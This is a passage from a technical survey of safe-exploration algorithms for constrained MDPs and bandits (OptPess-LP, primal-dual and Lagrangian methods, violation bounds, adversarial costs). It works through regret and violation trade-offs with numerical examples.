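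Intuitively, the bonus has to be larger because a learner that is unsure about the cost of π* can only play policies part of the way from π⁰ to π*. These policies earn less for now, but they produce the data that would let the learner move closer to π*, and the bonus has to make that data worth the lost reward.

### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, apply this idea to constrained Markov decision processes. Their first algorithm, OptPess-LP, assumes that the learner knows a safe policy π⁰ and its cost. As before, there are K episodes of H steps each, S states and A actions, and ζ now refers to the total cost of an episode, so it can be as large as H. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

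1. As in OptCMDP, it estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past visits. It computes a single width β for each step, state and action, which shrinks like 1/√n in the number of visits.
2. It adds (1 + HS)β to each estimated cost. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The HS covers errors in the transition probabilities, since each of the S possible next states may be more likely than estimated and can affect the cost of up to H remaining steps.
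3. It computes the pessimistic cost of π⁰ under the estimated transition probabilities. If this is at least (τ + c(π⁰))/2, the midpoint between the safe policy's true cost and the limit, the learner plays π⁰ for the whole episode.
4. Otherwise, it forms the set of all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. It picks the one with the highest optimistic reward, using a bonus enlarged by a term of order H/ζ, and plays it.

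The third step deals with the start of learning, when the learner has so little data on the states π⁰ visits that even π⁰ looks unsafe. The learner plays π⁰ anyway, relying on prior knowledge rather than the estimates. Once the pessimistic cost of π⁰ falls below the midpoint, at least half of ζ is left for experiments, and policies close to π⁰ also pass the test. In the running example, the midpoint is 0.06, and with the widths used so far, the cautious policy's pessimistic cost is sure to fall below it after about 6,000 observations.

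The fourth step is a linear program with on the order of SAH unknowns. Every policy in the set is feasible as long as each estimate's error is no larger than its width, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learner plays a feasible policy in all K episodes. The guarantee covers only expected costs, so the realised cost in an episode can still exceed the limit.

The regret comes from two sources. The first is the episodes in which the learner plays π⁰. Their number is at most of order H⁴S³A/min(ζ, ζ²), which grows only logarithmically with K. Each of these episodes loses at most H in reward. The second is the estimation error in the remaining episodes, which the enlarged bonus multiplies. Together they give

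regret ≤ order of (H³/ζ)√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/min(ζ, ζ²),

up to logarithms. Liu, Zhou and colleagues list an earlier algorithm, C-UCRL, that also had zero violation, but its regret grew like T^(3/4) and it had to know the transition probabilities.

OptCMDP, the relaxed method, has no 1/ζ in its bound. Its leading term, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues give it, is H²√(S³AK), so OptPess-LP's is larger by a factor of H/ζ. In the earlier problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and with ζ = 1, OptPess-LP's bound allows about 400 million episodes in which it runs only the safe policy, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its regret bound is not useful until about a billion episodes have passed. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm may do far better, but its widths are large. With these numbers, step 2 adds 201β to every estimated cost.

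The guarantee also assumes that π⁰ is safe. If it isn't, the learner starts by playing an infeasible policy and may continue for a long time. Not knowing the policy's cost is less of a problem if the policy is safe. Pacchiano and colleagues describe a bandit version in which the learner first plays the safe action repeatedly to estimate its reward and cost. This adds regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but in proportion to 1/ζ² when the margin is small.

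### OptPess-PrimalDual

The second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only a number c⁰ below the limit and the assurance that some policy has that cost, not the policy itself. Since the learner can't guarantee that the first episode is safe, Liu, Zhou and colleagues settle for the weaker goal of keeping the total signed violation below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes.

The learner uses optimistic estimates for both reward and cost, as OptCMDP does, so that it explores freely. Caution comes from a separate tightening term ε_k, which is the same for every policy in episode k and shrinks roughly like 1/√k. The learner enforces the tightened limit with a price λ that starts at zero. In each episode it does two things:

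1. It plays the policy that maximises the optimistic reward minus the optimistic cost times λ/η_k, where η_k = ζH√k is a scaling factor and ζ = τ − c⁰. This is an ordinary problem with a single reward, so the learner can solve it by working backwards from the last step, which is faster than a linear program.
2. It updates the price to λ + c̃_k + ε_k − τ, or to zero if that is negative. Here c̃_k is the optimistic cost of the policy it has chosen.

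The price therefore rises whenever the estimated cost is above τ − ε_k. The proof of bounded violation follows from this rule. The update raises λ by at least c̃_k + ε_k − τ in each episode, so after K episodes

Σ (c̃_k − τ) ≤ λ − Σ ε_k.

The true signed violation is larger than the left-hand side by the total estimation error, so it is at most that error plus λ minus the total tightening. The estimation error is about 8H²√(S³AK log K), and λ is of order H²√K. The formula for ε_k makes the total tightening about 10H²√(S³AK log K), which outweighs both, so the violation is at most a constant that doesn't depend on K.

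The mixing inequality bounds the reward lost by tightening the limit. The total reward in an episode is at most H, so tightening the limit by ε_k loses at most ε_k H/ζ, and the sum over all episodes is of order (H³/ζ)√(S³AK). The regret bound therefore grows at the same rate as OptPess-LP's.

The constant can be very large. It includes the violation from the early episodes, when the tightening is so large that there may be no policy that satisfies the tightened limit. In the problem with 20 states and ζ = 1, ε_k falls to half of ζ only after about 1.8 trillion episodes, with a 5% chance of error. Even without constants and logarithms, the bound on the signed violation is about 4 billion. OptCMDP's bound on the positive violation, in the form given above, is about 20,000√K, which stays below 4 billion for the first 40 billion episodes. The result shows that violation need not keep growing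 with K, but it gives no practical assurance of safety for a problem of this size.

The bound also covers only signed violation, so it permits unsafe episodes if safe ones offset them. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study a learner that starts without a known safe policy and faces a limit at every step, where safe steps don't offset unsafe ones. The learner first treats every action as possibly safe. It removes an action if the optimistic estimate of its cost exceeds the limit, or if the action has led to a state with no acceptable actions left.

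Their bound on the total positive violation grows like H√(SAK). If the cost of every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, the bound grows with K only as a power of log K. Violations still occur because the learner has to try some unsafe actions to find out that they are unsafe.

### Linear bandits

In many problems the actions are related, so playing one gives information about the others. The simplest model describes each action by d numerical features and assumes that its average reward and average cost are weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights. The learner then only has to estimate 2d weights, even if there are infinitely many actions.

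Relatedness also lets a learner explore safely when the limit applies to each action. Pacchiano and colleagues require only that the learner can take any action on the line between the safe action and each of the others. Drug doses are an example, with no treatment as the safe action. The learner starts near the safe end and moves further along as its pessimistic cost estimates fall. Small steps are safe but less informative. At a tenth of the full dose, the effect on cost is a tenth as large while the noise is the same, so the learner needs a hundred times as many observations to estimate the full dose's cost equally well.

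Sanae Amani and colleagues took up this problem in 2019, in a version where the same unknown weights determine both reward and cost. Pacchiano and colleagues describe the 2019 algorithm as exploring first and then exploiting, with regret of order T^(2/3). Their own 2020 algorithm, OPLB, combines exploration and exploitation in every round by using pessimistic costs and optimistic rewards, and its regret is of order d√T/ζ. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so the newer rate is better by a factor of ten, ignoring constants, d and the margin ζ. However, the two settings differ, so the better rate applies to Amani's problem only in special cases.

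OPLB limits the expected cost of a randomised policy, so it also covers unrelated actions. For m unrelated actions, a simpler version called OPB solves a linear program in each round and has regret of order √(mT)/ζ.

The 2024 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues tightens the bound for linear problems to order (1 + (1 − r(π⁰))/ζ) × d√T, which also depends on the reward of the safe action. If that action earns nearly the maximum, a small margin does little harm, because falling back on the action loses little reward. In the running example, the ratio (1 − r(π⁰))/ζ is 0.5/0.08, or about 6. It would be about 1 if the cautious policy earned 0.92.

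They also compared their algorithm for limits on single actions with an earlier one that explores by drawing random weights consistent with the data. In simulations with 10 features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, theirs had lower regret at every limit, and both algorithms did worse as the limit became stricter. The results are averaged over only 10 runs, and the simulated rewards and costs were exactly linear. If the true costs are not linear, the widths can be too narrow and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

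### Large state spaces

OptPess-LP is impractical for large problems because it needs a separate estimate for every state and its linear program grows with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation to linear constrained decision processes, in which d known features of each state and action determine its reward, its cost and the probability of each next state. The learner knows the rewards and costs and has to estimate only the transitions.

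Linear bandit methods ensure that the safe action always passes the pessimistic test by treating it as a vector whose cost the learner already knows. This doesn't work for episodes, because the limit applies to a whole policy and a policy is not a single vector. The 2025 algorithm goes back to playing the safe policy outright when the learner is too uncertain. In each episode, it works through these steps:

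1. It gives every action a score, which is the optimistic reward plus a bonus, minus a weight λ times the pessimistic cost. A softmax policy then picks actions at random, choosing those with higher scores more often.
2. It tests the policy with a very large λ, which puts almost all the emphasis on safety. If even this policy has a pessimistic cost above the limit, the learner plays the known safe policy.
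3. Otherwise it tests the policy with λ = 0, which ignores cost. If that passes, the learner plays it.
4. If it fails, the learner repeatedly halves the interval between a λ that fails and one that passes. It then plays the policy with the smallest passing λ it has found.

The softmax makes the policy change gradually with λ. If the learner always took the action with the highest score, a tiny change in λ could switch it from a far too risky policy to a far too cautious one, and the search could miss the policies in between.

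The proof shows that the learner falls back on the safe policy in at most d³H⁴/ζ² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, because each such episode reduces its uncertainty about that policy. The proof then uses a mixture of π⁰ and π* as before. The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ζ, plus a term of order 1/ζ² that grows only logarithmically with K. Neither the regret bound nor the computing time depends on the number of states. An earlier algorithm by Arnob Ghosh and colleagues had a smaller regret bound, of order √(d³H⁴K), but it could break the limit, and its computing time grew like K^H, which is 10³⁰ operations for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps.

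The regret bounds of all these zero-violation methods contain √K or √T divided by the margin. The lower bound of Pacchiano and colleagues also depends on the margin, but in a separate term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* points out that it is still unknown whether a better algorithm could remove the margin from the leading term.

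### How much more data strict feasibility needs

Sometimes only the final policy has to be safe, for example because the learner trains in a simulator. The question is then how much data the learner needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to exceed the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility does not allow it to exceed the limit.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) compares the two directly by running the same algorithm with different limits. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Rewards and costs are discounted by a factor of γ per step. Let f be the largest error in the learner's planning and cost estimates, and let L = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter.

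If the learner relaxes the limit by 2f, the final policy loses at most 4f in reward and exceeds the original limit by at most 6f. If it tightens the limit by 4f, the final policy meets the original limit but may lose up to 16fL/ζ in reward. With L = 10 and ζ = 1, that is 160f, or 40 times the maximum loss under the relaxed limit. Tightening also requires f to be at most ζ/6, since a larger f could use up most of the margin.

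Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, also assume a simulator but measure reward and cost as long-run averages per step. Their bounds include M, which reflects how long the starting state can influence the results. The table compares both papers' bounds with those of Liu, Li and Yang (2026) for a learner that must collect its data by playing episodes. All entries omit constants and logarithms.

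| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of H steps, no simulator (Liu, Li and Yang) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | (H/ζ)² |
| Discounted, d features, simulator (Liu, Yang and Vaswani) | d²L⁴/ε² | d²L⁶/(ε²ζ²) | (L/ζ)² |
| Long-run average, simulator (Wei and colleagues) | SAM/ε² | SAM/(ε²ζ²) | (1/ζ)² |

The ratios are the same when the margin is measured per step. In the first two rows, ζ is the margin for a whole episode or a discounted total, so dividing it by H or L gives the margin per step. In every row, strict feasibility multiplies the data needed by one over the square of the margin per step. If that margin is 0.08, the factor is about 156.

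The mixing inequality shows that tightening by Δ in an episode of H steps loses up to ΔH/ζ in reward, so a learner must keep Δ below εζ/H to be sure of losing less than ε. Liu, Li and Yang set Δ to half this bound. Such a small tightening keeps the learner safe only if the cost estimates are equally accurate, so the learner has to estimate costs to within about εζ/H instead of ε. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which gives the factor (H/ζ)².

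Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/ζ². They construct families of problems that differ only in one transition probability, by an amount proportional to εζ. This difference changes which policies are both feasible and nearly optimal, so the learner has to detect it. The factor appears in both of their lower bounds. One covers only algorithms that sample every state and action equally often, but the other also holds for algorithms that choose their samples adaptively. Their upper bounds need an extra condition on how much the results of a policy can vary.

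Similarly, Liu, Li and Yang show that their strict bound matches an existing lower bound for learners with a simulator. That lower bound also applies to learners without one, because a simulator can always generate ordinary episodes.

Training for strict feasibility could also supply the known safe policy that OptPess-LP needs. A designer could find a strictly feasible policy in a simulator and then use it as π⁰ in the real world. A large margin matters more than a high reward here, because regret is proportional to 1/ζ and because a policy that barely meets the limit in the simulator could exceed it in the real world if the simulator is slightly wrong.

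## Charging a price for violations with Lagrange multipliers

Relaxing and tightening both restrict which policies the learner may choose. The third response leaves every policy available but puts a price λ on cost. A policy loses λ units of reward for each unit of cost above the limit and gains λ for each unit below it, and the learner adjusts λ as it learns.

### The Lagrangian

At price λ, the score of a policy is the Lagrangian:

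L(π, λ) = r(π) − λ(c(π) − τ), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose the running example has only the cautious and bold policies, with no middle one. The best feasible choice is then the earlier mixture, which uses the bold policy with probability 4/9 and earns about 0.678. The cautious policy scores 0.50 + 0.08λ and the bold one 0.90 − 0.10λ, so the bold policy scores higher when λ is small and the cautious one when λ is large. They tie at λ = 0.40/0.18, or about 2.22, where both score about 0.678, the same as the best mixture's reward.

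The match is not a coincidence. The best feasible policy π* never pays a net charge, so at every price its score is at least r(π*). The highest score at any price is therefore an upper bound on r(π*). If the learner can randomise, the lowest of these bounds equals r(π*):

min over λ of (max over π of L(π, λ)) = r(π*).

This is strong duality. It holds because the highest reward the learner can earn, plotted against the cost it may incur, forms a concave curve. The curve is concave because mixing two policies gives every point on the line between them. A straight line can therefore touch the curve at the limit τ without passing below it. The slope of that line is the correct price, λ*, which is the rate at which reward would rise if the designer loosened the limit slightly. Without randomisation the equality can fail. If the middle policy is available and earns 0.65, the lowest bound is still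 0.678, but no single feasible policy earns more than 0.65.

Strong duality does not require a positive margin, as *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) shows for long-run average rewards. The margin ζ matters because it limits how high the price can be. At λ*, no policy scores more than r(π*), and that includes the safest policy π⁰. So r(π⁰) + λ*ζ ≤ r(π*), which gives

λ* ≤ (r(π*) − r(π⁰)) / ζ.

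*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) uses the same bound for episodic tasks. In the two-policy example, the bound is 0.178/0.08, or 2.22, which is exactly λ*. If r(π*) is unknown, it could be as high as 1, so the learner must allow for multipliers up to 0.50/0.08 = 6.25. With a margin a tenth as large, that limit would be 62.5.

### Adjusting the price

Since the learner doesn't know λ*, it starts with some price and corrects it after each round:

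λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η(ĉ_t − τ)).

Here ĉ_t is the estimated cost of the chosen policy, and the step size η sets how fast the price changes. The price rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Efroni and colleagues built this rule into an algorithm called OptDual-CMDP, which uses the same optimistic estimates as OptCMDP. In each episode, the learner does the following:

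1. It finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward minus λ times the optimistic cost. As in OptPess-PrimalDual, it can do this by working backwards from the last step.
2. It updates λ using the optimistic cost of that policy.
3. It plays the policy and adds the results to its data.

For K episodes of H steps each, the step size is proportional to the bound on λ* divided by H√K. To set it, the designer needs at least rough estimates of the reward gap and the margin.

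A short proof shows what this achieves. Suppose the learner knows all rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1, and starts at λ = 0. The policy it plays scores at least as much as π*, so

r(π*) − r(π_t) ≤ −λ_t(c(π_t) − τ).

Squaring the update rule gives λ²_{t+1} ≤ λ²_t + 2ηλ_t(c(π_t) − τ) + η². Adding this up over T rounds and rearranging shows that the sum of the right-hand sides above is at most ηT/2, so the regret is too. The update rule also implies that λ rises by at least η(c(π_t) − τ) in every round. As in the proof for OptPess-PrimalDual, adding up these changes gives

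signed violation ≤ λ_{T+1} / η.

With η = 1/√T, the regret is at most √T/2 and the signed violation is at most λ_{T+1}√T. A positive margin keeps λ from growing indefinitely, because when λ is large the learner chooses policies with costs below the limit, which brings λ back down. When the learner has to estimate rewards and costs, the estimation errors add further terms of order √T.

The proof also shows why the early guarantees covered only signed violation. The multiplier λ is a running total that rises when the learner exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below, so a cautious round offsets an earlier violation. A bound on λ therefore bounds the net violation but not the number of times the learner exceeds the limit.

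### Why the learner keeps switching

In the two-policy example, the learner never settles on one policy. In a run of 10,000 rounds with known costs and a step size of 0.01, each bold round raises the multiplier by 0.001. The learner plays bold for about the first 2,200 rounds, until the multiplier passes 2.22. It then switches to cautious, which lowers the multiplier by 0.0008 per round, and soon switches back. From then on it plays bold in four rounds out of nine, as in the earlier cancellation example.

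| | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, 1/√T | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Bold rounds before the first switch | 2,223 | 22,223 |
| Signed violation | about 222 | about 2,222 |
| Positive violation | about 570 | about 45,700 |

When the number of rounds increases by a factor of 100, the signed violation increases by a factor of 10, as the √T bound allows, but the positive violation increases by a factor of about 80. A different step size would change the length of the first run but not the later pattern. Knowing the correct multiplier in advance wouldn't help either, because at 2.22 every mixture scores the same, as in the earlier two-state example.

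OptDual-CMDP can't avoid this pattern because its first step always produces a deterministic policy. Efroni and colleagues' other multiplier method, OptPrimalDual-CMDP, can randomise. It changes the policy gradually, multiplying each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's estimated score, but it can still overshoot. While the price is below 2.22, the probability of bold keeps rising, and it is well above 4/9 by the time the price reaches 2.22. The cost is then above the limit, so the price keeps rising. The probability of bold starts to fall, but the price falls only once that probability is below 4/9, and the cycle repeats.

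Efroni and colleagues believed the weaker guarantee reflected how these methods behave rather than a gap in their proof. They left open whether a multiplier method could have a bound on positive violation.

### How estimation errors affect the price

Errors in the cost estimate affect a multiplier method in two places. First, an error of e in a policy's cost changes its score by λe. At λ = 2.22, a confidence width of 0.049 in the cost becomes an uncertainty of about 0.11 in reward. When the margin is smaller, λ can be larger, and these errors matter more.

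Second, the errors change the multiplier λ itself, by ηe per round. If they are independent, they largely cancel out. If the learner updates λ with each patient's realised cost, 0 or 1, while playing the middle policy, each update has a standard deviation of 0.3η. After T rounds with η = 1/√T, λ has therefore drifted by about 0.3.

An error that repeats in every round accumulates instead. Suppose the original middle policy is available and its estimated cost stays at 0.097, below its true cost of 0.10. The price falls a little each time the learner plays it, until it reaches about 1.94 and the bold policy scores higher. The learner then plays the bold policy in about 3% of rounds, which brings the average *estimated* cost up to 0.10. If the estimate is 0.103, the price rises to about 2.41 and the learner plays the cautious policy in about 4% of rounds.

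A small error can therefore move the multiplier from one end of its range to the other while hardly changing the average policy. This makes the method less fragile than comparing the raw estimate with the limit, which in Sun's example lost a fixed amount of reward however small the error was. But the multiplier can't correct a persistent bias. If half of all injuries go unreported, as in the earlier case, the true rate ends up at about 0.20, twice the limit.

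### The first bound on positive violation

Müller and others proved a bound on positive violation for a multiplier method in 2023, but each of its steps required a lot of computation. The 2024 algorithm of Müller and colleagues was the first efficient one that updates the policy and the price together. They add two terms to the Lagrangian, with a small weight ν:

r(π) − λ(c(π) − τ) + ν × (entropy of π + λ²/2).

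The learner changes π to increase this expression and λ to decrease it. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions, so the first new term favours randomising. The second pulls the price towards zero, and the update becomes

λ_{k+1} = (1 − ην)λ_k + η(ĉ_k − τ),

kept between 0 and a maximum, λ_max.

In the two-policy example, mixtures no longer tie at any price. For each price, exactly one mixture scores highest, and it changes smoothly with the price. The learner can therefore approach a single combination of price and policy. Müller and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the learner's distance from this combination by about 1 − ην, up to a small remaining error.

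However, with this combination the learner settles slightly above the limit, because the multiplier λ stops changing only when c(π) − τ = νλ. With ν = 0.01, the final policy plays bold with probability 0.57 instead of 0.44 and exceeds the limit by 0.022. With ν = 0.001, the excess is only 0.0022, but the swings take longer to die down.

Müller and colleagues balance these effects with ν = K^(−1/7) and a step size proportional to K^(−5/7). They let λ_max grow like K^(1/14) because they need a larger λ_max to bound the violation of each limit when there are several. The excess per episode is then of order νλ_max, or K^(−1/14), which adds up to K^(13/14) over all episodes. This is the K^0.93 in their theorem, and it bounds both the positive violation and the sum of the shortfalls in reward.

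The result settled the question in principle, but its bound on the average violation shrinks very slowly. Halving the bound takes 2^14 (about 16,000) times as many episodes.

Their simulations were more encouraging. In the small random problem where the standard method kept swinging across the limit, the new algorithm's swings died down. Increasing the standard method's step size made its swings faster but no smaller. Müller and colleagues had to tune the settings to get these results, because the benefit took many episodes to appear with the values from their theorem. They also deliberately made reward and cost conflict, because a limit that is easy to meet causes no swings.

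### A price that is either zero or very high

Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reduced the rate to √T with an algorithm called CPD-PO. It adds nothing to the Lagrangian and changes only how the learner sets the price. After each episode, the learner checks the optimistic cost of the policy it has just played. If this is within the limit, the price for that episode is zero. If not, the price is

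λ_high = (H + 1)/ζ.

The penalty for a violation doesn't depend on earlier episodes, so a safe episode cannot reduce the penalty for a later violation. It has the same form as the fixed penalty for overspending in Sun's rule, but here it is large enough that no violation is worthwhile.

In the two-policy example, H = 1 and the high price is 2/0.08 = 25. A mixture's score rises at a rate of 0.40 as the probability of bold increases from zero to 4/9. Beyond that point, each unit of probability adds 0.40 in reward but subtracts a penalty of 25 × 0.18 = 4.50. The score therefore has a single sharp peak at 4/9, the best feasible mixture.

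The proof that this bounds positive violation uses strong duality, which implies that every policy satisfies

r(π) ≤ r(π*) + λ*(c(π) − τ).

If a policy breaks the limit and pays the high price, its score is therefore at most

r(π*) − (λ_high − λ*)(c(π) − τ).

Since λ* is at most H/ζ, the two multipliers differ by at least 1/ζ. An episode's score therefore falls below r(π*) by at least 1/ζ per unit of excess cost. A feasible policy incurs no penalty and earns at most r(π*), so no episode can score above r(π*) and offset another's shortfall. The total shortfall is of order √T/ζ, because scores now vary over a range proportional to 1/ζ. Dividing by 1/ζ bounds the positive violation by a term of order √T that doesn't depend on the margin ζ, but the regret bound is still of order √T/ζ.

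This proof assumes known costs. When the costs are estimated, the inequality holds only up to an error proportional to the confidence widths divided by ζ, and these errors add up to another term of order √T/ζ.

The learner also needs a policy update that works when the multiplier jumps between zero and λ_high. CPD-PO uses a method that Luo, Wei and Lee developed in 2021 for rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes. It adjusts the action probabilities separately in each state, so the learner doesn't have to solve a linear program.

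The rate is much better, but the bound's other factors are large. In the earlier problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound on positive violation is about 447,000√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound becomes informative only after about 2 billion episodes, compared with 72,000 for OptCMDP. Running CPD-PO also requires knowing the margin, because the formula for λ_high contains it.

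A mixture protects patients little better than a rotation does, so the gain is most useful when a moderate policy exists, such as a medium dose. The learner can then settle on that policy instead of alternating between too much and too little.

### When costs change from round to round

The bounds so far assume that the cost of each policy has a fixed distribution. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) uses a small game to show that this assumption is essential. In each round, the learner chooses a risky or a safe action without knowing whether the round is good or bad, and it must keep its average cost from exceeding 0.

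| | Good round | Bad round |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Safe action | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

If half of the rounds are bad, a learner that always takes the risky action earns 1 per round with an average cost of 0. But during a run of bad rounds, the learner has no guarantee that enough good ones will follow. An opponent can exploit this by sending bad rounds until the learner's overall share of risky actions is at most 3/4. It then sends good rounds until half of all rounds have been good, and repeats the cycle.

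If the learner's share of risky actions never falls to 3/4, the bad rounds never stop, and its average cost stays above 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. If the share does fall to 3/4, the good rounds that follow make up at most half of the new total, so at the end of the cycle the learner's share of risky actions and its average reward are both at most 7/8. Always taking the risky action would have earned an average reward of 1 and met the limit. So the learner either breaks the limit by a fixed amount per round or has a regret of at least T/8 at the end of every cycle.

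Mannor and colleagues also showed that, with a single limit, the best guarantee the learner can achieve is the lower convex envelope of the reward it could have earned in hindsight. In this game, the envelope is 1 − q, where q is the share of bad rounds. When half the rounds are bad, the learner can be sure of only 0.50 per round instead of 1.

### Easier benchmarks

Later algorithms get around this result by comparing the learner with something weaker than the best policy in hindsight, such as a fraction of the best reward. Suppose that costs are always within 1 of the limit, above or below, and that some safe policy's cost is at least ζ below the limit in every round. Then a mixture that plays any other policy with probability ζ/(1 + ζ), and the safe policy otherwise, stays within the limit in every round, however the costs change. The learner can match this mixture and earn at least ζ/(1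 + ζ) of the best reward. If ζ is 0.08, this is only about 7%.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of this kind for a multiplier method called PDB-PS. If the costs have a fixed distribution, the same algorithm has regret and signed violation of order √T. The designer doesn't have to know whether the distribution is fixed, and the learner observes only the rewards and costs of the actions it takes.

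PDB-PS also doesn't require the margin as an input. Its methods for updating the policy and the multiplier have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run. If the multiplier stayed too high for long, the losses over that stretch would be much larger than the safest policy's, which the regret guarantee rules out. The multiplier therefore stays bounded without a preset cap based on the margin.

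But for a single limit, this argument requires the margin to be at least H√112 × T^(−1/8). With one step per round and a margin of 0.08, that takes about 10^17 rounds. Before then, only the weaker bound of order T^(3/4) applies, and it relies on capping the multiplier at T^(1/4).

Another option is to compare the learner only with policies that are feasible in every round. In Mannor and colleagues' game, this excludes the risky action, which breaks the limit in every bad round. PDB-PS has regret and violation of order √T by this standard. Roy and Das (2026), in *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, obtain √T bounds on regret and positive violation with costs that can change arbitrarily, and without a margin or a known safe policy. They adapt a 2024 method by Sinha and Vaze that uses the same benchmark. Each episode requires only one projection, which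 moves the updated solution to the nearest allowed point.

A third approach keeps the original benchmark but limits how much the costs change. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* measures the change by C, the total distance over all rounds between the average costs and some fixed set of costs. If the middle policy's cost is 0.15 instead of 0.10 in 10,000 of a million rounds, C is 500. A learner that sees the cost of every action after each round has regret and positive violation of order √T + C, or about 1,500 in this example.

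A learner that sees only the cost of the action it takes has to explore more. It first tries all actions equally often for about T^β rounds, where the designer chooses β. With β = 1/2, the violation bound is again about 1,500, but the regret bound is of order √T + C√T, or about 501,000. With β = 3/4, the regret bound falls to about 47,000 and the violation bound rises to about 32,000.

### Doing without a margin

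Most multiplier methods rely on the margin to bring the price back down. When no policy is below the limit on average, nothing does this reliably. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, solve the problem by subtracting a small amount R_t from the running total in every round:

Q_{t+1} = Q_t + (cost in round t − limit) − R_t.

The Lagrange multiplier is γ_t exp(γ_t Q_t), where γ_t shrinks like 1/√t, so the multiplier rises steeply once Q_t is well above √t. When the multiplier is steady, R_t shrinks at about the same rate as γ_t. The signed violation equals the final Q plus the sum of the R_t. That sum is of order √T, up to logarithms, and Q can grow only to about √T log T before the multiplier is large enough to deter further violations.

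Yu and colleagues prove that the regret is of order √T and the signed violation of order √T log T when costs are random. An earlier method by Hao Yu and others had a violation bound of order √T/ζ, which is useless when the margin is zero. In this setting, the learner sees the whole reward and cost function after each round, including for actions it didn't take, so a doctor who sees only the result of the treatment each patient received could not use the method directly.

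They also explain why Sinha and Vaze's method does not solve the problem for random costs. Its benchmark must stay within the limit in every realised outcome. If a cost of 1 means an injury, only a treatment that never injures anyone qualifies, and the running example has no such treatment. Yu and colleagues instead compare the learner with the best policy whose expected cost is within the limit.

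In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for a margin by not using multipliers. In each episode, their algorithm WC-OPS chooses a policy whose optimistic cost estimate is within the limit, as OptCMDP does. With random costs, its regret and positive violation are both of order √T, and neither bound depends on the margin.

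To react faster when costs change, WC-OPS tracks its total observed violation and gives new observations more weight once that total exceeds a threshold of order √t. After 10,000 visits to a state, a new observation normally has a weight of 0.01%, but this can rise to 1% or more. The signed violation then stays of order √T even if the costs change arbitrarily. WC-OPS is again guaranteed only a fraction of the optimal reward, and that fraction depends on a margin that must hold for every action the safe policy may take.

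In simulations with random costs, WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP and violated the constraint less than both OptCMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP. OptPrimalDual-CMDP, the multiplier method, also had the highest regret of the three.

In some settings, regret must depend on the margin. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove that when a learner must respect the limit in every episode while rewards change arbitrarily, its regret is at least of order √T/ζ + 1/(dζ). Here d is the margin of the safe policy the learner starts with, and ζ is the largest margin of any policy. Their proof doesn't settle whether the √T/ζ term is unavoidable when rewards have a fixed distribution.

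The MA-OPS algorithm matches this bound. It first uses the known safe policy to search for a safer one without breaking the limit, then uses the safer policy to explore. If the known policy costs 0.09 and the safest costs 0.02, this reduces the bound for a million rounds from about 100,000 to about 14,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Multipliers or explicit policy sets

The table compares the main algorithms when costs have a fixed distribution. The rates omit logarithms and all factors other than the number of episodes.

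| Algorithm | How it enforces the limit | Violation bound | Margin | Main computation in each episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Relaxed set of policies | Positive, √T | Not needed | Linear program |
| WC-OPS | Relaxed set of policies | Positive, √T | Not needed | Convex program |
| OptDual-CMDP | Price with a running total | Signed, √T | Sets the step size | Planning with one reward |
| Müller and colleagues | Price that shrinks in each step | Positive, T^0.93 | Sets the step size and maximum price | Evaluating the current policy |
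| CPD-PO | Price of zero or λ_high | Positive, √T | Sets the high price | Evaluating and adjusting the current policy |

Policy sets are the better choice on guarantees alone. They have the best rate for positive violation, and they work even if the best policy is the only feasible one. They also exclude a policy as soon as its optimistic cost exceeds the limit, whereas a multiplier with a running total responds only gradually. In the two-policy example, a learner that starts at λ = 0 plays the bold policy over 2,000 times before it first switches, even if it is given the exact costs. Starting at λ = 2.22 avoids this first run, but by the proof above it increases the regret bound by up to about 2.5√T.

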